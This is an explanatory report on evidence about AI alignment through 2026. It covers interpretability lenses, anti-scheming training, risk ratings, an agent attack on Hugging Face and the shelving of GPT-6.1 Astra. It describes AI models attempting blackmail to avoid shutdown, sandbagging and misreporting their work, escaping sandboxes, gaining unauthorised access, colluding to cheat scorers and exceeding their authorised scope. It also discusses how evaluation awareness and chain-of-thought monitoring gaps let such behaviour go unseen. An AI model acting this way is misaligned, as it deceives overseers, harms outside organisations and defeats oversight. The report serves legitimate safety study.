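To read a new set of activations, researchers multiply it by J and apply the model's usual output step, which ranks words. The top-ranked words are those that this internal state would, on average, make the model more likely to say, now or later. Averaging removes effects specific to one text. A probe may pick up information that a model stores but never uses, whereas J is calculated from the measured effect of activations on what the model says. The lens also doesn't require researchers to choose a concept in advance.

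Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional scenario that sometimes leads models to attempt blackmail. In the scenario, an AI assistant with access to a company's email discovers that an executive is having an affair and intends to shut the assistant down that day. While the model was reading the emails, before it had written anything, the lens listed "leverage", "scandal" and a fragment of "blackmail". It also listed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests the model had recognised the scenario as artificial.

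In May 2025, Nanda suggested using interpretability to change whether a model believes it is being tested. Gurnee and colleagues tried a version of this by removing the directions for "fake", "fictional" and related words from the model's activations. The share of runs in which the model said the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 ordinary runs but in 13 of the 180 altered ones, or 7%. If the ordinary runs had been independent trials, the clean record would have put an upper bound of about 1.7% on the failure rate. The experiment is therefore a concrete case of evaluation awareness making a test record look better than it should. The model still refused in the large majority of altered runs, usually on ethical grounds.

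Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the paper. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Nanda cautioned that removing the directions may simply have stopped the model from saying words such as "test", and that a model is likely to behave differently if it hasn't written that it is in a test. He still expected some real effect.

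The lens also helped explain misbehaviour that auditors had already noticed. During Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in some software and decided to insert one and claim to have found it. The lens listed "panic" when the model changed course and "fake" as it wrote that it would add the bug, before it had written any word connected with deception. In an audit of Opus 4.5, an AI auditor gave the model made-up search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported invented research progress instead. The lens listed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model saw the results as an attempt to manipulate it. Nanda found the case very impressive and said this explanation would not have occurred to him on a first reading of the transcript.

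### Tests on models trained to misbehave

Gurnee and colleagues also examined two models with known problems. One had learned to cheat on programming tasks and had become more broadly misaligned as a result. They counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" appeared near the top of the list as the model began to answer 40 ordinary programming requests. These words appeared often in the misaligned model and almost never in a comparison model. Safety training weakened this signal but did not remove it, and the model still misbehaved on programming tasks after that training. The signal was absent on requests unrelated to programming.

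The other was the model from the blind auditing experiment. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared near the top of its list even when the prompt was to multiply 17 by 23, and neither appeared in a comparison model on any prompt. The logit lens, an older method that applies the output step directly to the activations, without J, found neither word.

Both detections are real, but the researchers already knew what was wrong with each model and which words to count. An auditor starting from nothing would have had to notice "reward" and "bias" among ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant". Nanda also warned that training a model to have a particular flaw can leave it thinking about that subject all the time. A flaw that developed by accident during ordinary training might leave a much fainter trace.

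The lens can only identify concepts that have a single word or fragment in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate entries. Some of the lists it produces make no sense. The researchers found that models do much of their routine processing outside the representations that the lens can read, and they warn that a sufficiently practised misaligned behaviour might also bypass those representations. An empty reading is therefore limited evidence that a model is behaving well, because a model that had misbehaved many times during training might do so again without representing the decision in a form it could put into words.

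Nanda's team reproduced several of the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, but its versions of the poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because the model was weaker or the team made mistakes. The method takes little compute. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over a thousand texts, but Nanda's team used 25, and a rough version for a model with 397 billion parameters took about an hour on eight processors. Nanda planned to try the method in audits of Google's Gemini models.

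He had moved away from trying to decipher everything a model thinks, and wanted the lens for what he calls model forensics: when a model has done something strange, investigators use the lens to suggest possible reasons, which they then check by other means. He expected many false alarms, and did not expect the lens to reliably flag everything important. "Basically no existing interpretability technique meets this bar," he wrote. That bar is stricter than Anthropic's "most model problems", but he is a leading researcher in the field and was writing less than six months before 2027. He had also become less critical of sparse autoencoders, which he now described as useful but somewhat limited and flawed.

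### Interpretability in Anthropic's assessments before release

In February 2026, Anthropic set a more modest goal, now archived in its *Previous goals* (2026). By October, its alignment assessments were to use interpretability in a way that produced "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". Anthropic had high confidence of achieving the parts of the goal that did not involve interpretability, but only moderate confidence for those that did. One reason was that applying the techniques to a new frontier model might take longer than the time available before its initial release. The goal also allowed Anthropic to use internal-only models temporarily before the audit was complete. In the terms of the timing condition, R(C) could come before even this partial evidence was ready.

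Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October 2026. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) says that interpretability has become an important part of its alignment assessments and that all recent system cards, the reports that accompany new models, include evidence from it. This is considerable progress from April 2025, when Amodei said the company had just begun to try applying the methods to model problems. But the update doesn't say whether this evidence revealed anything that behavioural tests had missed, which was the standard set in February. Testing its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models could have produced a detection rate, but Anthropic says it did this less extensively than it intended.

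The company gave no replacement target for interpretability and said it was reflecting on which alignment goals are most effective. The roadmap does not mention Amodei's 2027 goal, but it says Anthropic's systems could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. The models the goal was meant for may therefore arrive at about the same time as the goal's deadline.

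Researchers have shown that interpretability can detect some problems. In a blind test, they found an objective that had been planted in a model, but they did not establish that the internal tools were necessary. In commercial models such as Opus 4.6, the lens has helped to explain behaviour that auditors had already found suspicious before using it. To show that they had met Anthropic's goal of detecting most problems, researchers would need an estimate of how many problems a commercial model has, and nobody has one. To show that detection was reliable, they would also need rates of misses and false alarms on problems they did not choose. In July, Nanda was still asking for data on false alarms from the J-lens. A developer could already use a suspicious internal reading as a reason to delay a release, but a clean reading would add little to a safety case until those rates are known.

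## Alignment training: the fall in measured misalignment during 2025

Developers have so far been better at changing how models behave than at reading their internals. In early 2025, several leading models lied, cheated on programming tasks or tried to blackmail people in tests. By the end of the year such behaviour had become much rarer, and some researchers concluded that alignment was easier than they had feared.

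### How developers shape a model's behaviour

Alignment training starts with a model that has learned to predict vast amounts of human text. Such a model can imitate many characters, called personas, some of them malicious. It has also gained a good understanding of human values. Transformer reports that in 2019 Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun were still debating whether AI could ever learn human values. The remaining task is to make the model act on that understanding consistently.

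One method rewards behaviour that fits a written document, which OpenAI calls a specification and Anthropic a constitution. The model answers a large number of prompts, and a grader, often another AI model, scores each answer against the document. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the aim is to maximise

average of r(x, y) over the training prompts.

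This formula does not include the model's reasons, so a model that gives an answer because it shares the document's values would earn the same reward as one that gives the same answer because it wants a high score. In a version called deliberative alignment, the model also learns to cite and apply the specification in its written reasoning. This gives overseers more to check, although a model could learn to write acceptable reasoning whatever its real reasons are.

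The other method is to choose training data that steers the model towards a well-behaved character. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, explains in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* how this might instil traits that are hard to reward directly. The model in Anthropic's blind auditing experiment acquired its hidden objective partly from documents describing an AI that panders to reward models. Researchers then trained it to show some of the biases in those documents, and it also picked up biases they hadn't trained. Hubinger suggests doing the same with good traits, by describing a well-behaved AI in full and rewarding the traits that are easy to check, in the hope that the model would pick up the rest.

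Training data can also make a model less aligned. Hubinger notes that models that learn to cheat on tasks during training can become misaligned much more broadly. Inoculation prompting, in which trainers tell the model that cheating is acceptable in this exercise, partly remedies this. The model may still learn to cheat there, but it is less likely to develop a general tendency to defy its developers.

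### What automated auditing found

Jan Leike's essay *Alignment is not solved* calls automated auditing the best overall measure of alignment so far, though a very imperfect one. A researcher gives an AI auditor a scenario, such as one where the target model is a shopping assistant on the dark web or faces imminent shutdown unless it harms people. The auditor talks to the target and tries to get it to misbehave. A separate AI judge then reads the exchange and scores the target's behaviour. Developers can compare successive models by repeating this over many scenarios.

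Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025. Early versions of Opus 4 had deceived at record rates, but the company removed most of this behaviour before release. Leike was nervous enough that year to write an internal memo about the trend, which he says did not age well. The audits found Sonnet 4.5, released on 29 September, much more aligned than either May model, and Opus 4.5, released on 24 November, better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved at around the same time, and Leike judged GPT-5.2 to be about as aligned as Opus 4.5.

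These comparisons rely on scenarios, auditors and judges that Anthropic chose. The company also uses the results to decide what to fix, so scores may improve faster than behaviour in situations that nobody audits. But Leike says fixed tests and users' impressions also indicated improvement.

The most striking fall was in agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent takes harmful action on its own initiative, such as blackmailing someone to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic made example responses for the model to imitate, prompts for reinforcement learning, and synthetic data for training the reward model. Leike reports that the rate of agentic misalignment fell to "essentially 0" with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there.

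Some of the improvement probably depended on Sonnet 4.5 recognizing that the situation was artificial, since it attempted blackmail in 7% of runs when Gurnee and colleagues suppressed this recognition. That rate is still well below what one would expect from the early 2025 models, most of which, according to Leike, would readily blackmail people.

Leike has some evidence that evaluation awareness played only a minor part in the fall. While developing Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed a dataset that it found was causing a lot of this awareness. If awareness had been hiding a great deal of misbehaviour, removing the data should have exposed more of it. Instead, the final model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. Leike does not extend this conclusion to other companies' models.

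He thinks the main lesson is that simple interventions work very well, but adds that it would also be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as capable. A certificate that relies on alignment training would therefore have to be renewed after any substantial further training.

### Training models not to act covertly

Blackmail in a test is easy to spot, but a scheming model would try to avoid notice. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study with OpenAI, examined covert actions, including lying, sabotaging useful work and sandbagging (deliberately performing badly in a test). The researchers put models in situations where acting covertly would help them achieve a goal, without telling them to do so.

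They then trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, on a specification that prohibited covert and deceptive actions and explained what to do when this prohibition conflicted with other goals. The training used a narrow set of situations in which a model could gain by secretly breaking rules, while the 26 tests ranged much more widely, from software engineering to corporate settings and game-theoretic problems. The researchers also counted how often each model's written reasoning mentioned being tested.

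| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training | Mentions of testing before | Mentions of testing after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions fell about thirtyfold in both models in situations unlike those used for training. Some of the remaining cases were serious. The models sometimes ignored the specification, or discussed it and acted covertly anyway, and in a few very rare cases they invented new principles.

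The rise in evaluation awareness makes the result harder to interpret. The researchers altered o3's reasoning about whether it was being tested and showed that such reasoning makes it act covertly less often. But explicit reasoning about testing can't explain the whole fall. Even if every run that mentioned testing would otherwise have ended in a covert action, those runs would account for only 4.5 of the 12.6 percentage points for o3 and 5.5 of the 8.4 for o4-mini. These figures don't limit how much of the fall could come from awareness that the models don't put into words.

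One test shows why a model's reason for behaving well matters. Researchers asked o3 to grade a transcript of itself sandbagging, and told it that it would not be deployed if the sandbagging were discovered. Sometimes o3 answered honestly only because it had worked out that its alignment was being tested. In rare cases, it believed a statement that nobody could check its reasoning, and deliberately reported that no sandbagging had occurred.

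Evaluation awareness also rose without any safety training. During an experimental OpenAI training run devoted to capabilities, explicit mentions of testing rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. Developers who wait for more capable models may therefore find them harder to test, even if alignment training doesn't contribute to the problem.

The study also tested the method on a version of o4-mini that the researchers had first trained to sabotage its successor. Anti-scheming training largely suppressed this hidden goal, but further probing found cases where the model acted on it. The researchers did not make the model resist the training, though a capable schemer might. When they gave more capabilities training to an anti-scheming model without the planted goal, its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, and it became slightly more likely to treat the principles as suggestions rather than rules.

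Apollo Research concluded that the method as studied would not be enough for future models. In July 2026 Apollo reported that the reinforcement learning used in production makes models more inclined to do whatever they believe their grader rewards. In October it reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, sometimes considers how its actions during training will shape its later behaviour. A model must do this before it can deliberately protect a goal from training, though exploiting the effect requires much more than considering it.

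### What optimists infer from the results

Leike is optimistic partly because measured misalignment fell while developers kept increasing the amount of reinforcement learning. Some researchers had expected large amounts of this training to make models pursue their own aims and deceive people to achieve them, and early models trained this way had seemed to confirm that.

Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. His essay *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* argues that models are basically coming to do what people intend, though he says he is not fully convinced. He had expected training pressure to produce alien values, as in the classic account of losing control of AI, but he finds today's models really nice and somewhat naive.

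He also argues that developers can survive many failures and learn from each one. This would not work if one new model could suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Garriga-Alonso thinks this is unlikely because new models require a lot of capital, improve relatively slowly during training and have so far followed a smooth trend.

David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, made the largest revision. According to Transformer, in January 2026 he cut his estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment makes no further progress. He found current models more aligned than he had expected, and was optimistic about using weaker, trusted models to help oversee stronger ones.

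Bayes' rule gives an idea of how strong the evidence for such a revision has to be:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | extinction) / P(evidence | no extinction).

At the midpoints of Dalrymple's two ranges, his odds of extinction fell from about 0.82 to 0.07. To justify that change, the evidence would have to be about twelve times as likely if AI does not cause extinction as if it does. He may have had several reasons for the revision, but the good behaviour of current models can account for much of that factor only if they would probably have behaved worse in a world where alignment eventually fails.

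### Hubinger's hard cases

Hubinger disagrees on this point. He thinks most current models are pretty well aligned, but he would expect much the same at this stage whether alignment turned out to be easy or hard. He borrows a scale of difficulty from his colleague Chris Olah, which runs from inventing the steam engine, through the Apollo programme, to solving P versus NP, an unsolved problem in mathematics. If developers only have to train away misbehaviour that is easy to detect, the problem is at the steam-engine level and he expects them to succeed, but he sees little evidence against it being at the Apollo level.

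One reason is that people can still read a model's transcripts and tell what went wrong. Leike shares this reservation and calls today's work alignment "on easy mode". Once models take actions people can't understand, developers would be trying to improve a test score without being able to inspect or fully trust the test.

The other reason concerns how models generalise. In early 2024, Hubinger listed three ways training might produce a misaligned model, and estimated the chance that each would be catastrophic:

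- He gave 5–10% to the possibility that learning to predict text produces a misaligned agent by itself. He has since lowered this to 1–5%, because large models trained only on prediction have continued to act as predictors.
- He gave 10–15% to the possibility that reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned persona. This has happened, but developers could catch the personas concerned because they wrote down their misaligned reasoning and misbehaved openly in artificial scenarios.
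- He gave 20–25% to the possibility that extensive training on long tasks in the real world produces an agent with long-term goals of its own. When he wrote the essay in late 2025, developers had done little such training.

Hubinger expects misaligned personas to become harder to catch. A weak model imitates a superintelligence poorly, so a persona based on one earns little reward in training. A stronger model can imitate one better, so training may favour its best guess at how a real superintelligence would behave. If that guess is misaligned, it will probably be better at hiding than a persona based on a science-fiction villain. The guess might be incoherent, since no training text comes from an actual superintelligence, but Hubinger's argument doesn't need an accurate imitation, only a persona that performs well and hides its aims better than today's.

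He argues that training on long tasks, such as running a company over several years, rewards a model for acquiring resources and influence. Enough of this training may turn the model into a coherent agent with long-term goals. Most such agents would try to preserve their goals, and behaving well during training is one way to do so. The model then earns the same reward as an aligned one, so training no longer corrects its goals, which can drift arbitrarily far from what anyone intended.

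The most doubtful step is the claim about most coherent agents. Developers start with a model that already behaves fairly well and train it to accept correction, rather than drawing one at random from all possible agents, and it may stay that way. But if a model can do its tasks well only by seeking power, training will keep only the characters that seek it. The disagreement with Garriga-Alonso is therefore mainly about how far future training will push models away from their present good character, and results from 2025 can't settle that. His point about learning from failures also depends on developers noticing them. A misaligned model that helped to train its successor could pass on its goals without an obvious failure.

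Hubinger wants researchers to create such problems on purpose in small experiments, using models whose misalignment they understand. He suspects that these experiments will eventually provide the strongest evidence that a training process is safe, because nobody will be able to judge the finished model reliably. He thought such experiments were just becoming possible for long-horizon training. Alignment training still relies heavily on people reviewing results and trying again.

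### Better behaviour and higher stakes

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked at Harvard and OpenAI, takes a position between these views. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he writes that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. The graphs illustrate his intuitions and contain no measurements. A simple formula captures the idea:

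expected harm = n × p × s,

where n is the number of occasions on which a model could do serious harm, p is the chance that it does so on each, and s is the average harm. If p halves while n and s both double, expected harm still doubles. Barak says developers have not fully solved dishonesty, reward hacking or resistance to deliberate attacks, and that models fall far short of the reliability that high-stakes uses require. Stuart Russell puts the shortfall at a factor of millions, if AI is to be as safe as society expects nuclear reactors to be.

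Barak is more optimistic about oversight. He thinks models have arguably passed the point where people can supervise them reliably and at scale, yet alignment has continued to improve. He links this to the absence of very significant scheming or collusion, which lets developers use some models to monitor others. If he is right, part of Hubinger's hard problem has already arrived without stopping progress. Hubinger thinks it hasn't arrived, because models produce long and complex transcripts but nothing that people fundamentally can't understand. Both would expect much more trouble if models began to scheme. Barak warns that even measuring alignment would then be hard, since models already know a good deal about their own situation.

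### Anthropic's risk ratings

Anthropic's risk reports show how one developer weighs this evidence. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe as very low, but not fully negligible. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 nearly the same rating in February 2026.

The April report on Claude Mythos Preview fits Barak's description. Anthropic called the model the best-aligned it had released, yet rated its risk, though very low, as higher than before. The model was significantly more capable than its predecessors, and people let it work with more autonomy.

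On 24 July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still rated the risk from Claude Fable 5 as very low. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August raised the company's rating to low. The report covered Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, and a more capable unreleased model. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during evaluations. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* also points to behaviour in tests, where Mythos 5 misled people about the quality of its work and, when several agents had to compete, shut down a rival.

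Anthropic bases "low" on several judgments. It thinks its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without being caught. It expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about. It also thinks a model is very unlikely to have severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects its behaviour generally. If a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that other safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

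The claim about undiscovered misalignment rests on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of how Anthropic trained these particular models, and its alignment assessment. Each alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them. If each independently cut the odds by a factor of three, the four together would cut them by a factor of 81. But several depend on how models behave under observation, and a model that recognised tests could weaken all of those at once. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

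Because the rating depends partly on what the models are unable to do, it does not establish that they are aligned. That part of its basis will weaken as capabilities grow.

METR provided an outside check in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which it describes as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication but redacted nothing. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi says the review questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low.

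Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, kept the rating at low, as did the company's November assessment of Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively agrees with the Mythos rating but complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes".

Some of that data shows how quickly developers can reduce a known problem. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5 came out months after Anthropic had brought agentic misalignment down to about zero,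 so the training that removed that kind of misbehaviour had not prevented this one.

Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that it was being evaluated. If it recognised nine out of ten scenarios as tests and never escaped in those, the measured rate of 3.1% would mean it escaped in 31% of the rest. The measured rate could also be too high, if the model escapes more readily when it suspects a test because it expects to do no harm. Anthropic acknowledges that this suspicion makes behaviour in real settings harder to predict, and says it also draws on monitoring during training, reviews of internal use, outside testing and interpretability.

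## Failures of trained alignment in 2026: the Hugging Face attack and GPT-6.1 Astra

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had only asked them to solve tasks from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark in which each agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program. The instructions ruled out other approaches, and OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Anthropic has disclosed similar events. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* reports that these affected outside organisations, including some US government websites.

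Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. An internal research model accounted for about 95% of the activity. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. OpenAI had switched off Sol's cybersecurity filters for the evaluation, but as far as the investigators knew, it had not built either model to misbehave.

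### Why the agents attacked

ExploitGym's developers estimate that about 30–40% of its programs are impossible to exploit through the specified flaw. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. They soon had a way to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would check how they got them. They then spent much of their joint effort making the cheating look legitimate. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, though some wanted answers to particular tasks, or resources the group could share.

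Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realised the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group to cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some even risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which is hard to explain if each agent only wanted a high score for itself. One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. The agents may have extended that habit to a situation where nobody wanted it, but the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

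The agents concealed a good deal, but almost always to deceive the automatic scorer. Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026) describes attempts to deceive people as rare. In a representative example of the worst cases, an agent submitted a harmful software change with a misleading description. This looks more like very large-scale reward hacking than scheming, since the investigators did not find agents hiding a long-term aim from their overseers. That is only moderately reassuring, because reward hacking was enough to make the agents attack another company.

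The attack also shows a weakness in measuring failure rates one agent at a time. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of them. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. The 3/n rule for clean test records assumes independent trials, but in this case one agent's discovery changed the situation for hundreds of others. Testing the same agents separately could have produced a low failure rate and given little information about what they would do together.

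The seven questions that OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on in advance did not include whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The three investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. This was far too much for them to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. Those agents made errors that took the investigators some time to notice, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. The account of the attackers' motives therefore depends partly on one of the models that took part, which is the problem scalable oversight is supposed to solve.

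### What failed in the training

On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay that uses the attack to explain what current alignment training lacks. He distinguishes goal alignment, whether an AI system tries to accomplish the goal it has been given, from value alignment, whether it holds to its principles in unfamiliar or adversarial situations. The attackers failed at both, since they broke their instructions and did things they knew were unethical. Pachocki considers value alignment more important in the long run.

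According to Pachocki, the agents did refrain from social engineering (manipulating people to gain access to a system). The misleading description in Greenblatt's example comes close to an exception. But the agents took other actions that were out of scope and against the spirit of values they had learned in other settings. Pachocki thinks this happened because rewarding good behaviour, though it can work very well on average, depends on which situations the overseers covered in training and how the model generalises from them.

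A made-up example shows how a good average can hide this. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of the situations its training covered and in 50% of those it didn't. If training didn't cover 1% of the situations the model meets, it misbehaves about 0.6% of the time. If that share rises to 20%, it misbehaves about 10% of the time, although the model hasn't changed. An agent that spends days looking for a way around an impossible task will probably meet many more unusual situations than one that solves its task or gives up, so even a small gap in training can make it fail often.

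Giving a model a good character through chosen data should help to fill such gaps, but Pachocki writes that this character may not survive further optimisation. If a model with generally aligned thoughts is trained hard enough on very difficult objectives, it can learn to use motivated reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal. He believes this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model.

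This is a problem for the optimistic reading of 2025. Garriga-Alonso's case for alignment by default rests largely on the good character of current models, but developers keep adding reinforcement learning on longer and harder tasks. The anti-scheming study found a small example of the same effect, as covert actions became slightly more common after more capabilities training. Developers therefore have to test whether a model's good character holds under the kind of pressure it will meet in use, though neither that result nor the attack proves that it will fail in general.

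Pachocki also says that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release that month, is "significantly better aligned than GPT‑5.6 Sol", and he credits advances the company had long been working on. Results from outside tests are more mixed. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Apollo Research found much less falsification of data than in Sol, but substantially more reasoning about being tested. Some tests of Astra also found supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software the target depends on. In a minority of cases, these occurred even when the testers had made the scope explicit.

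Even if the improvement is real, Pachocki doubts it will be enough, because progress in alignment that generalises "may not sufficiently outstrip progress in general model intelligence". On this view, alignment has to advance faster than capability because stronger models meet less familiar situations and can do more harm in them.

### Reading a model's reasoning for signs of intent

There is no satisfactory theory of how models generalise, and Pachocki thinks one is unlikely soon without help from more powerful AI. He therefore regards the ability to check alignment as arguably more important than the training methods. OpenAI's main bet for such checks has been chain-of-thought monitoring, reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misaligned intent.

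*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak et al., 2025) gave two good reasons to expect this to work. First, a language model's activations pass through a fixed number of layers for each token it produces, which limits how much it can work out in one pass. For a harder problem, it has to write down intermediate steps and read them back, so a complicated plan to deceive somebody should show up in its written reasoning. Second, models struggle to keep information out of their reasoning even when told to.

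Pachocki also argues that if developers reward only the outcome and never the reasoning, training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its reasoning. OpenAI tried to follow this approach from the start. When it released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the reasoning from users, mainly to avoid later pressure to make it look acceptable.

Researchers from several leading AI companies wrote in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that chain-of-thought monitoring lets some misbehaviour go unnoticed. The obvious gap is misaligned behaviour that needs no written reasoning.

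The Hugging Face attack shows how useful readable reasoning can be. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' dataset expressed interest in tampering with the records of their work, and about 7% of the transcripts contained actions whose recorded results were false. The cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. The agents also did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer with access to the full transcript could have read it, so the investigators could often read why an agent had joined. In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last one. A future incident may well leave investigators less to read.

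OpenAI's own evaluations suggest that this kind of evidence is getting weaker. Pachocki gives three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and the use of tools. Developers have to supervise many of these interactions, so it is harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
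- Models have become much smarter even without written reasoning, so they can do more without leaving a trace.

Korbak had foreseen much of this in a November 2025 talk, less than a year before Pachocki's essay. He listed four threats: reasoning that drifts away from legible English, direct training pressure on the reasoning, indirect pressure from other training, and a move to reasoning in internal representations instead of words. Pachocki's first reason is one way that indirect pressure can arise. Pachocki's second reason undermines one of Korbak's two grounds for confidence, that models are bad at suppressing information, and his third undermines the other.

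A safety case depends on the share of misaligned actions that the monitor catches. Missed actions weaken a clean record just as recognised tests do. A record that would bound the failure rate at 0.1% with a perfect monitor bounds it at only 1% if the monitor catches a tenth of misaligned actions. A developer can estimate this share by planting misbehaviour, but has to repeat the estimate for each new model because a stronger model may need less written reasoning for the same act. If the share falls unnoticed, a clean record will be weaker evidence of safety than the developer thinks.

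Pachocki does not think the decline is inevitable. He hopes to learn more about how different training objectives affect reasoning, and to train monitors that also have access to a model's internals. OpenAI already uses a version of the second idea. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's activations and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. This is estimated to add 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored activity. The classifiers share the limits of the probes described earlier. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to become an increasing bottleneck for AI progress in general.

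### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. Citing the Wall Street Journal, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. In some tests it misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

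The same model had become better at completing complex tasks and less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", stopping before the work is finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Training could make an agent more persistent but worse at staying within scope, because a reward for finishing also favours an agent that doesn't stop to ask permission. The investigators called the main model in the Hugging Face attack the "highly-persistent internal model". However, OpenAI had not established the cause of the regression in GPT-6.1 Astra and said it would investigate.

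On a favourable reading, the tests worked, because they found a problem before the model reached the public and OpenAI gave up a planned release as a result. If developers can keep catching problems before release and acting on them, occasional failures of training will delay releases rather than cause disasters.

That is true, but we can't tell from one rejected model how many bad ones the tests would pass. GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved where testers could see it, which a scheming model would try to avoid. Apollo also found evaluation awareness in GPT-6 Astra, which makes good results harder to trust. Jain spoke of a particularly high bar for models that OpenAI releases to users, but a developer may start relying on a model internally much earlier. OpenAI had introduced a separate alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra that could block internal use, which is closer to what the timing condition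 requires.

OpenAI's next steps also affect how much the tests can prove. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and use reinforcement learning to reward correct behaviour. That may fix the problem, but repeated attempts give a misaligned model more chances to pass. If a misaligned version has a 10% chance of passing and a developer tests five such versions independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Training directly on the behaviour that the tests measure could raise that chance further, unless the developer keeps some tests out of training.

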